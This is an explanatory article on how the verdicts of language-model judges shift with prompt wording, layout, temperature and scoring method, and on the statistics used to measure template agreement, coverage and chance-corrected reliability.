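# Prompt sensitivity of language-model judgements: measuring consistency across templates, reporting coverage and handling conflicting verdicts

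## How a language model's answer becomes a label

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work by continuing the text they receive. People often give them a text and a short list of options (true or false, toxic or not toxic, reply A or reply B) and ask them to choose one. The chosen option is the model's judgement, or verdict, and a model used this way is a judge.

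Several fields now use language models as judges. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, a benchmark that tests judges with reworded instructions, describe how models that score other models have displaced human annotators across much of AI evaluation. Researchers also use judges to annotate data. Studies of toxic conversation online have relied mostly on Perspective API, a Google scoring service that closes at the end of 2026. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, expect language models to take over this measurement, and tested seven of them on news comments, including two on a full corpus of 1.25 million. Online platforms are also moving to language models for content moderation. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, explain that the model receives the platform's policy as part of its prompt and has to interpret it case by case. For safety testing, Biskupski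 and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models as judges of whether another model had produced harmful or illegal content, or whether a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round its safeguards, had worked.

In any of these settings, changing only the wording or layout of the request can change the label, and sometimes the model returns no usable label. Either problem can arise at several points in the processing of a single comment.

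### One comment, three prompts

Take the comment "I recommend you also read this awesome article", left under a news story. A moderator wants to know whether it is toxic. The comment is the item. The moderator does not write a fresh request for every item but drops each one into a template, a fixed wording and layout with a slot for the text. Here are three such templates, made up for illustration:

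> Template A: Is the following comment toxic? Answer YES or NO only. Comment: {comment}

> Template B: Decide whether the comment below is toxic. Reply with one word, YES or NO. Comment: {comment}

> Template C: How toxic is the following comment, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely)? Reply with a number only. Comment: {comment}

Template B is a paraphrase of Template A. It changes the wording but keeps the same question, options, option order and layout. Template C makes a structural change because it alters how the question is posed. Other structural changes include swapping the order of the options, asking for an explanation before the verdict, and asking for free text instead of a choice between fixed options.

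To turn a rating between 0 and 100 into a label, somebody has to choose the cutoff above which a comment counts as toxic, and that choice can make a large difference. Yue and Vance asked Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, to rate comments on this scale and also to choose among four levels from "very toxic" to "not toxic". With the four levels, the model called 22% of the comments toxic or very toxic, whereas human crowd raters had called 7.6% toxic. For the 0–100 ratings, Yue and Vance set the cutoff so that the model flagged exactly as many comments as the raters had.

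Paraphrasing a template can accidentally reverse what an answer means. An early version of JudgeSense included a template that asked whether a response contained factual errors, so YES meant "inaccurate" there but "accurate" in the other templates. A judge that answered both correctly was therefore recorded as inconsistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues noticed the fault because the apparent rate of flips (changes of label on the same item after a change of prompt) was almost identical for every judge, which suggested that the problem was in the template rather than the models. They have since withdrawn that version.

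Yue and Vance report that Claude Haiku labels the example comment toxic, but not toxic when "they" replaces "you". This edit changes the comment itself, whereas prompt sensitivity concerns cases where only the template around the comment changes.

### Reading a label off the output

A model's output begins as numbers. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and after reading the prompt it computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function, which *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) sets out, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

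$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $K$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which matters when the model generates text.

Anyone with access to these probabilities can get a label without having the model generate any text. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*: take the distribution after the prompt's last token, compare the tokens that stand for the options (YES and NO, for Template A), and assign the option with the highest probability. This yields a label even when the probabilities of all the options are small, and Pecher and colleagues warn that the choice can then be close to random. If YES has a probability of 0.03 and NO has 0.02, the label is YES, although the other tokens have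 a combined probability of 0.95.

The common alternative is to apply a threshold to a probability. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, returns a probability that a text breaks a policy, computed from its scores for "Yes" and "No", and Chance and Chang set the threshold at 0.5. The choice of threshold can affect the labels as much as the choice of model does. Yue and Vance flagged 57.0% of the corpus when they included every comment that the open model Qwen2.5-7B gave a toxicity probability above 0.5. Using the same prompt and probabilities, they flagged 7.6% when they included only the highest-scoring comments, matching the number that crowd raters had called toxic.

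In the second method, the model writes its answer and the evaluator then searches the text for a label. Pecher and colleagues use string matching: they assign a label if exactly one of the permitted labels occurs in the text, and otherwise leave the item unlabelled. An output is a valid label if a stated rule can map it to exactly one permitted option. Such rules need care because "not toxic" contains "toxic", so many evaluators ask for a format that is easy to parse. Biskupski and Kleber compared four: a verdict at the end of the text, a verdict in double brackets, a reply that contains a JSON object (a small block of data with named fields), and a reply that is only a JSON object. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably produced the brackets and the embedded JSON. Few models returned pure JSON consistently, and the verdict at the end also gave uneven results. Biskupski and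 Kleber then kept only models that produced valid JSON in at least 90% of replies, except for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It tended to leave out closing brackets or put stray spaces in field names, but they made their parser more forgiving so that they could keep a leading model.

A model's measured accuracy can differ greatly depending on whether its label is read from token probabilities or from generated text. Pecher and colleagues had the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B classify the sentiment of short texts, using ten prompts that contained no instruction. Its average accuracy was 69% by token probabilities and 4% by generated text. The second figure is far below chance because the model usually continued the text without producing a label. With prompts that named the task and the options, accuracy was 85% by token probabilities and 73% by generated text.

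The first method has a further problem with models trained for conversation, which may open with a word that isn't part of the verdict. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives two examples. In "I believe the answer is A", the label comes at the end, so the first token doesn't show it. The reply "A possible answer could be C" starts with an article that can be mistaken for option A. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first token and the written answer disagreed more than 60% of the time in the worst case. The effect on scores varied widely between models. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma-7B scored 30.2% on a multiple-choice test by first token and 50.8% by written answer, while Mistral-7B scored 53.2% and 53.6%. These models are small and now old. In JudgeSense, where most of the judges are newer and the label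 comes from the text, seventeen of twenty-five judges produced no unreadable output on a yes-or-no question about facts.

Finally, the label goes into a table with the labels of other items, where readers can no longer see how it was produced. Chance and Chang compared nine systems on 300 posts containing slurs, testing whether each could tell reclaimed from derogatory use. Some of the systems could not answer that question directly, so Chance and Chang counted certain outputs as "derogatory". These were a verdict of "unsafe" from the moderation model LlamaGuard 3, a verdict of "harmful request" from another, WildGuard, a ShieldGemma probability above 0.5 and a Perspective score above 0.7. For ShieldGemma, they state the assumption this requires, that the slur drove the verdict. A post flagged for some other reason would still have been labelled "derogatory".

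### Temperature and repeated runs

A model writes its answer one token at a time, normally drawing each token at random according to its probability. Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely tokens. Suppose that after Template A the only possible tokens are YES and NO, and that the logit of YES is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1, YES has a probability of 0.73, so about 27 in 100 identical requests return NO. The probability of YES rises to 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.62 at a temperature of 2. By convention, a temperature of 0 means that the system always takes the most likely token.

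Repeated runs often differ even at temperature 0, and Anthropic's reference for programmers has warned that results at this setting "will not be fully deterministic". Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the main cause to changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers can alter the last digits of the sum. Batch size affects how the chips split up and order their additions, so the logits for the same request shift slightly with the server's load. Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the software kept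 the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

A shift this small can change a one-word verdict only when the options have nearly equal probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation and found it negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so verdicts on borderline comments are the most likely to change between runs. The risk is probably greater for a judge that writes an explanation before its verdict, because two runs can diverge at any token.

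A judge's self-agreement is how often it repeats its label on an identical prompt, and it varies widely. When Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5 relabel some 60,000 comments, 2.4% of its flags changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured self-agreement at temperature 0 and found 100% for the older Claude Haiku 4.5 on yes-or-no questions about facts, and 63% for a DeepSeek model that rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Users cannot always set the temperature to 0. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let them set the temperature, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets it can return an error.

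### Accuracy, stability and coverage

Once the labels are in the table, we can evaluate them in three ways, but a good score on one is little evidence of a good score on the others.

Accuracy measures how often the judge's labels match gold labels, which usually come from people. Gold labels also depend on a rule. In Yue and Vance's corpus, a comment is labelled toxic if at least half of its raters (most often four people) called it toxic or very toxic.

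Measuring stability means comparing the judge's labels with one another, which requires no gold labels. The simplest measure is agreement across templates, the share of items that get the same label under, for example, Templates A and B. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a judge that is wrong about every item, but wrong in the same way under both wordings, gets a perfect score. So does a judge that answers YES to everything. Conversely, a judge can be equally accurate under both templates and still be unstable. If it mislabels ten comments out of 100 under Template A and ten different ones under Template B, its accuracy is 90% both times, but 20 comments have changed label. This may be tolerable for a study that needs only the overall error rate, but it is less so for the people who wrote those comments.

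Coverage is the share of all attempted items for which the judge returned a valid label. When Bellibatlu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which of two medical passages better answered a query, it returned a valid label in 583 of 1,000 calls. The rest were refusals, where the provider declined to answer, or malformed output, where the answer was complete but matched neither option. Accuracy on valid labels excludes these cases, so it can make a judge look better than it is. A judge that labels 40 of 100 comments and gets 38 right has 95% accuracy by this measure, but the moderator still has 60 comments to deal with. In safety testing, the missing labels may be for the inputs where the judge is needed most. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop three OpenAI models from their comparison because content filters blocked inputs that looked illegal or harmful, which made up much of the material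 the models were meant to judge.

### Three views of the instability

On one view, a verdict that flips under a paraphrase is a weakness of the model, because a judge that gives two verdicts on one question measures poorly, however accurate it may be on average. On a second view, much of the instability comes from scoring rules that compare tiny probabilities or miss a label in the text, and from prompts that don't make clear which answers are allowed. On a third view, instability is a property of the question, because a new wording or scale may slightly change what is being asked, which makes the prompt part of the measurement. Biskupski and Kleber count every pairing of a model with a prompt as a separate judge, which fits the third view.

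These views differ on four practical questions. The first is how many of the flips would have occurred anyway if the identical prompt had been sent twice. The second is whether a missing label counts as a disagreement, as an error or as nothing. The third is whether the flips change a study's conclusion, since flips that lean one way may overturn a conclusion that might stand if they cancelled out. The fourth is whether a comment labelled toxic under Template A and harmless under Template B should be put to a vote among more templates or left without a verdict.

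## How stability across templates is calculated

The simplest measure of prompt sensitivity is the spread of accuracy. An evaluator runs the same items through several templates, computes the judge's accuracy under each and subtracts the lowest figure from the highest. A judge whose accuracy ranges from 85% to 92% across templates has a spread of seven percentage points.

A judge can have a small spread and still change many of its labels between templates. The judge described earlier was 90% accurate under both templates, so its spread is zero, but it changed its label on 20 of 100 comments. A judge that makes the same ten mistakes under both templates and never changes a label also has a spread of zero. On any task with two labels, if the error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ add up to at most 1, the share of items whose label differs can be anything from the spread, $|e_1-e_2|$, to $e_1+e_2$.

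Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, found that a model's accuracy can stay nearly constant while many of its individual answers change. They ran Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro five times, using the same prompt but different random seeds. Accuracy varied by only 2.3 points, but two runs gave the same answer just 54.4% of the time, and all five agreed on only 37.9% of the questions. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another without changing its accuracy.

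### Counting agreement item by item

The alternative is to compare the labels of each item directly. Let $m$ be the number of templates, $N$ the number of items and $n_{ic}$ the number of templates under which item $i$ gets label $c$. Mean pairwise agreement is the share of template pairs that give an item the same label, averaged over the items:

$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

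The unanimous share is the proportion of items that get the same label under all $m$ templates. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) calls it output consistency and treats it as the traditional measure against which to check a newer one.

As an example, take five items that a judge labels harmful (H) or safe (S) under four templates, T1 to T4:

| Item | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Agreeing pairs | Normalised entropy |
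|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H | H | H | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| 2 | S | S | S | S | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| 3 | H | H | H | S | 3 of 6 | 0.81 |
| 4 | H | S | H | S | 2 of 6 | 1 |
| 5 | S | S | S | H | 3 of 6 | 0.81 |

Twenty of the 30 pairs agree, so mean pairwise agreement is 0.67. This is the probability that two different templates, picked at random, give the same label to a randomly picked item. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because the minimum with four templates and two labels is 0.33. Even an item whose labels split two against two has two agreeing pairs out of six.

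The unanimous share is 0.40, meaning that for two items out of five, the verdict is the same whichever of the four templates the evaluator chooses. This measure is easy to explain to someone who has to act on the verdicts, but it depends on the number of templates. If a judge labels every item H with a probability of 0.9, independently under each template, its expected pairwise agreement is 0.82 however many templates there are. Its expected unanimous share, however, falls from 0.82 with two templates to 0.59 with five and 0.04 with thirty. Unanimous shares from studies with different numbers of templates are therefore not comparable.

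Both averages can also hide a single bad template. In the example, T1 and T3 agree on all five items, but T1 and T4 agree on only two, and eight of the ten disagreements involve T4. A table of agreement for each pair of templates shows this. Checking it can avoid wrongly blaming the judge for a faulty paraphrase, like the one in JudgeSense that reversed the meaning of YES.

### Sensitivity and consistency

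Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, start from the distribution of labels that an item receives across rephrasings of a prompt. If $p_i(c)$ is the share of rephrasings that give item $i$ label $c$, and there are $C$ possible labels, the item's sensitivity is its normalised entropy:

$$S_i=-\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_i(c)\ln p_i(c)$$

Sensitivity is 0 when every rephrasing gives the same label and 1 when the labels are spread evenly over all the options. The five items above have a mean of 0.52. Entropy rises steeply as soon as any label differs, so a three-to-one split already scores 0.81, and a mean of 0.52 does not imply that half the verdicts change. The mean is useful for comparing judges or prompts on the same task, and the values for single items show which verdicts depend most on phrasing. Dividing by $\ln C$ makes comparisons between tasks harder,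 because an even split between two labels has a sensitivity of 1 if there are only two options but 0.26 if there are fourteen.

Consistency compares different items that have the same gold label. For two such items, $i$ and $j$, it is one minus the total variation distance between their label distributions:

$$C_{ij}=1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{C}|p_i(c)-p_j(c)|$$

Errica and colleagues average this over all pairs in a class to measure how similarly rephrasing affects the items in it. If items 1 and 4 in the example are both truly harmful, their shares of H are 1 and 0.5, and their consistency is 0.5. When sensitivity and consistency are both high, the same rephrasings probably cause the same mistakes throughout the class, and a better prompt may help. When sensitivity is high and consistency is low, Errica and colleagues suspect that the classifier itself is the problem.

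They tried both measures on five datasets. The tasks included sorting questions by the type of answer expected, deciding whether one statement follows from another, and assigning texts to one of 14 categories. Four models (Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) labelled the items at temperature 0 using 30 versions of the task description. These were the original and machine-written rephrasings that were longer, shorter or padded with unnecessary words. Each model used three kinds of prompt: a plain list of the classes, a list with a description of each class, and a list with one example of each. They put outputs without a valid class in an extra class, which is one of several ways to handle missing labels.

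Errica and colleagues found almost no correlation (-0.03) between sensitivity and consistency after excluding cases where sensitivity was below 0.05. Low sensitivity does not guarantee high consistency. On a dataset of scientific papers, Llama-3 had a sensitivity of only 0.04 with the plain prompt, but a consistency of 0.48. Its labels hardly changed when the prompt changed, yet papers from the same field often got different labels. When labels are that stable, consistency mostly reflects accuracy.

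Adding descriptions of the classes to the prompt also had mixed effects. It reduced Mixtral's sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.01 on CB, a small three-way task, but raised Llama-3's from 0.16 to 0.21 on a yes-or-no task.

The most practical result came when Errica and colleagues ranked the questions in one dataset by Llama-3's sensitivity. The top ten all asked for a date, such as when the telephone was invented. The gold label for these was "Number", which the prompt had not made clear. After they added a sentence saying so, correct labels for the ten questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. They chose the fix and tested it on the same ten questions, so the gain on other questions may be smaller. Still, they didn't need gold labels to find the problem, because sensitivity is calculated without them.

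### Correcting for chance

Some agreement is luck. If a judge labelled comments at random, calling 95% of them harmless, two templates would still agree on 90.5% of the comments. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists devised in 1960 for pairs of human raters, adjusts for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_c q_c\,r_c$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The shares of items that get label $c$ from each rater are $q_c$ and $r_c$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. To measure stability, we treat two templates as the two raters.

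With more than two templates, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which takes mean pairwise agreement as $p_o$ and computes $p_e$ from the label shares pooled across all templates. In the five-item example, ten of the 20 labels are H, so chance agreement is $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$ and kappa is $(0.67-0.5)/0.5=0.33$. Agreement is therefore one third of the way from chance to perfect, so a reader who saw only the 0.67 would probably think the judge more consistent.

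Chance correction can reverse a comparison between tasks. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) had five models judge texts from 12 datasets under an original prompt and four paraphrases. The share of identical verdicts was 0.32 on yes-or-no tasks and 0.14 on tasks with a rating scale. The 0.32 must be the share of cases where all five verdicts match, since five yes-or-no verdicts always agree on at least 40% of their pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower for the yes-or-no tasks, at 0.21 against 0.28. Identical verdicts are more likely to occur by chance when there are only two options.

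Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, which makes little sense for ratings. A summary that gets 4 under one template and 5 under another is a milder case than one that gets 1 and 5. Weighted kappa takes this into account:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{k,l}w_{kl}\,o_{kl}}{\sum_{k,l}w_{kl}\,e_{kl}}$$

The $o_{kl}$ are the observed shares of items rated $k$ under one template and $l$ under the other, and the $e_{kl}$ are the shares expected by chance. Linear weights use the distance $|k-l|$, so the second summary counts four times as much as the first. Quadratic weights use $(k-l)^2$, so it counts sixteen times as much. Since the choice can change the result, a study that reports weighted kappa should state which weights it used.

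Kappa is also common in studies that compare judges with people. In *Reliability without Validity* (June 2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot replies or calls a tie, raw agreement with human experts was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with raw agreement of 85%.

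Chance agreement can explain only part of the gap that Norman and colleagues attribute to it. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, so raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78. The raw figure excludes comparisons that the experts called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably comes from ties on which the judge and the experts disagree. The warning against relying on raw agreement is still valid, but the size of the gap doesn't measure what share of the agreement was due to chance.

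Norman and colleagues also show that a judge can be highly repeatable without being stable in other ways. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for agreement between repeated runs, where 1 is perfect, but its verdict changed on 19% of the comparisons when they swapped the order of the two replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988, and swapping the order changed 12% of its verdicts. A judge that favours whichever reply comes first will reliably repeat its verdict if the order stays the same.

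### The objection from label frequencies

Statisticians have long objected that kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. To see the effect, it helps to rewrite the formula in terms of flips. If $F$ is the share of items that change label between two templates, then $p_o=1-F$ and

$$\kappa=1-\frac{F}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose two templates disagree on eight of 100 comments. If each template calls 50 comments toxic, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.84. If each calls only five toxic, chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is 0.16, although raw agreement is 92% in both cases. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case in which kappa is negative despite high observed agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the problem tends to arise once one label accounts for more than 60% of items, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes it for Fleiss-type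 measures. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court rulings, reports the same problem with weighted kappa on rating scales where most items got the same rating.

This matters for judges because harmful content is usually rare. Two common alternatives are PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK is a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels. For two labels, AC1 sets chance agreement at $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of one label. In the example with five toxic comments, PABAK is 0.84 and AC1 is 0.91. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports both and omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately imbalanced.

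But the low kappa in this example also reflects real disagreement. If each template flags five comments and eight comments flip, the two templates together flag nine comments and agree on only one of them. A moderator who removes flagged comments would want to know that, and neither 92% nor 0.91 would suggest it. A researcher who wants only the overall share of toxic comments may not care, because it is 5% under both templates. It therefore makes sense to report kappa together with raw agreement and the label frequencies. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) largely does this, giving raw agreement next to two chance-corrected measures so that readers can tell erratic judges from imbalanced labels.

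### Reliability coefficients from educational testing

A related criticism concerns statistics that evaluators have borrowed from classical test theory, the mathematics behind school and psychological tests. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, published in September, examines three of them. The best known is KR-20, which measures how well the parts of a test hang together:

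$$\text{KR-20}=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

For a judge that marks answers against a checklist, $K$ is the number of points on the checklist, $p_j$ is the share of answers credited with point $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is attractive because it needs only one run and no gold labels.

Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short science answers against checklists of ten points. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, the judge was wrong about 4.7% of the points and KR-20 was 0.5223. Zhu had constructed the answers and knew which points each contained, so he could also compute KR-20 for a marker that makes no mistakes, which was 0.5231. Because the two values are nearly identical, 0.52 can't be taken as the judge's reliability.

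KR-20 depends mostly on how much the answers differ in quality. When they differ widely, the total scores vary more and KR-20 rises. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers differed moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu points out that the near-match between the judge and the perfect marker was partly a coincidence, because errors that cluster in the same answers can raise KR-20. The main argument doesn't depend on that match. With one judge and one prompt, nothing about the judge varies, so its effect on KR-20 can't be separated from that of the answers using its verdicts alone.

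Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge needs either gold labels or a prompt that varies. Agreement across templates meets this condition because the templates vary the prompt. A coefficient that is a ratio still depends on which items the evaluator chose, so Zhu recommends reporting how varied they were. Kappa also depends on the choice of items. Almost any judge will look stable on a set of obvious cases and erratic on a set of borderline ones.

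### The Prompt Stability Score

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, take their measure from the social sciences, where researchers routinely check whether human coders agree. It is based on Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between labels of the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the items. For unordered labels and complete data, $D_o=1-A$ and

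$$D_e=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of times label $c$ occurs among all $n$ labels. In the five-item example, $D_o$ is 0.33, $D_e$ is 0.53 and alpha is 0.37. This is slightly above Fleiss' kappa because alpha corrects for small samples, and the two converge as the number of labels grows. Alpha can also take account of distances on a rating scale and cope with items that lack some labels.

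The Prompt Stability Score comes in two versions. The first applies alpha to repeated runs of the same prompt, as if one coder had labelled the texts several times. The second applies it to paraphrases of the prompt, as if several coders had worked from slightly different instructions. Barrie and colleagues tested both, mainly with GPT-3.5, on twelve labelling tasks, such as telling whether a tweet came from a Republican or a Democrat. For the repeated runs, they ran each prompt 30 times on up to 500 texts, and most tasks scored above 0.8.

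A program called PEGASUS paraphrased each prompt ten times at each of 25 temperature settings. Higher settings produced versions further from the original, some of them garbled. This was deliberate, to test how far a prompt can drift before the labels change. The instruction about output format stayed the same throughout. Scores generally fell as the temperature rose, as expected with garbled prompts. More worryingly, on some tasks they fell quickly even at low temperatures. One of these tasks was to guess whether a voter had backed Biden or Trump from a profile that left out party and ideology. A newer GPT-4o model was more stable on other difficult tasks but about equally unstable on this one, which suggests that the profiles contained too little information.

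Barrie and colleagues set no pass mark but advise researchers to investigate scores below 0.8, a common guideline for alpha. Because alpha depends heavily on label frequencies, a score of 0.75 may be less worrying on a task with rare labels than on a balanced one. A low score for paraphrases also reflects any noise the judge shows on identical prompts, so it is best compared with the score for identical prompts. All of the paraphrase runs cost about $158, and for most tasks a 2% sample of the data, costing about $3 in total, showed the same basic trends.

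### Measures based on probabilities and correctness

Two other measures look beyond the labels themselves. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measure how much the probability of a response changes when the prompt does. For $N$ versions of a prompt $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and the responses $y_1,\dots,y_N$ that they produce, the index is

$$\psi=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\left|\ln P(y_j\mid x_i)-\ln P(y_j\mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

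where $L_j$ is the length of response $y_j$ in tokens. The final score is the average over all questions. Suppose that a judge answers YES to two templates, with a probability of 0.95 under one and 0.60 under the other. Every measure of agreement is perfect, but POSIX is 0.46. It can therefore give early warning of a verdict that is close to flipping. The drawback is that it requires token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't release.

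Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, changing the layout of the prompt had far more effect than paraphrasing it. For Llama-3 8B, the index was 1.11 for layout changes and 0.11 for paraphrases. Paraphrasing usually mattered more when the model wrote free text, so a low score for one kind of change is poor evidence that the score for another will be low.

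PromptSensiScore, which Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, introduced, compares how well the model does on the same item under different prompts. For each item, they take every pair of prompts and compute the average absolute difference in performance:

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}|Y(p_i)-Y(p_j)|}{\binom{m}{2}}$$

$Y(p)$ is 1 if the answer under prompt $p$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For open-ended tasks, it is a quality score between 0 and 1. The final score is the average of $S$ over all items, and Zhuo and colleagues generally regard values below 0.1 as robust. They abbreviate it to PSS, which is also the abbreviation for the Prompt Stability Score, but a high value of their score means instability rather than stability.

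When there are only two labels and two verdicts differ, exactly one of them is correct, so PromptSensiScore equals one minus pairwise agreement. In the five-item example it is 0.33 whatever the gold labels are. With three or more labels, the score can miss changes from one wrong label to another. For example, if a passage is "partly relevant" and the judge calls it "relevant" under one template and "irrelevant" under another, both verdicts are wrong and the score is zero.

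The table lists what each measure requires and where it can be misleading, assuming every template returned a valid label for every item.

| Measure | Needs gold labels? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy spread | Yes | Flips that leave the number of errors unchanged |
| Mean pairwise agreement | No | How much of the agreement is luck |
| Unanimous share | No | The difference between one dissenting template and an even split |
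| Sensitivity (normalised entropy) | No | Which templates cause the conflict |
| Consistency within a class | Yes | The difference between a judge that always gives one label and one that answers at random, since both score near 1 |
| Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa | No | The size of disagreements on a rating scale |
| Weighted kappa | No | Whether a few large disagreements or many small ones lowered the score |
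| Prompt Stability Score (alpha) | No | In the paraphrase version, how much of the instability is the judge's own noise |
| POSIX | No, but it needs token probabilities | Whether any label changed |
| PromptSensiScore | Yes, if there are more than two labels | Switches between wrong labels |

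## The view that instability is a weakness of the model

When a judge's labels change with the template, one explanation is that the model is at fault. Someone who understands the question "Is this comment toxic?" will give the same answer when asked to "decide whether the comment is toxic", and an extra space or a missing comma will make no difference. On this view, a model that changes its answer is responding to something other than the meaning, so its accuracy under a single template may overstate its ability, because part of that accuracy comes from a lucky choice of words.

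Much of the early evidence concerned layout. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) defined a grammar of prompt formats that differ in details such as capital letters, spaces and separators. Their method, FormatSpread, samples these formats and measures the gap between the best and worst accuracy. On some tasks, formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

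The argument is harder to reject when a task leaves no room for interpretation, because errors are then hard to blame on the question. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models whether a word or number belonged to a short list. They used 2,880 templates, one third in English and two thirds in Python, and more than 60 million prompts. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered that "East" was not in the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades), but answered incorrectly when the last two suits were swapped. Average accuracy was 98.6%, which left around 800,000 wrong answers. Hergert and colleagues conclude that the models' understanding of sets is fragmented. However, the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, made more than half of the errors, and some templates produced perfect accuracy.

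Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, want evaluators to report prompt sensitivity as a dimension of a model's capability instead of averaging it out as noise. They rewrote each of 12,000 instructions ten times, had Qwen-plus answer every version and another model score the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also had more stable scores ($R^2=0.70$), which they take as a sign that quality and stability have common causes. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since one bad answer among eleven both lowers the average and widens the spread. Their remedy also fits awkwardly with blaming the model, because it changes the prompt, for example from "Check the inputs" to "Validate function parameters". Such rewrites reduced the variance of scores on coding tasks by 40.7%.

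### What Brittlebench tested

The most detailed evidence comes from Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), whose Meta-led study, *Brittlebench*, first appeared in March and had a major revision in October. They altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, one maths benchmark and one programming benchmark in ways meant to leave the answers unchanged. They tested six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

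There were four kinds of changes. Word-level changes include typos, missing small words such as "of", extra spaces, and words split in two or run together. Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end of the text. Augmentation adds material such as a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory rewording. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which replace words, rearrange the syntax or reword the question freely.

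The models were answering exam questions, not judging texts, and many of the changes were to the part that a judge would treat as the item, not to the template around it. The results are still relevant to judges because a multiple-choice answer is also a label from a fixed set. But they don't show how much accuracy a judge would lose if the typos were in a moderator's instructions and the comment stayed the same.

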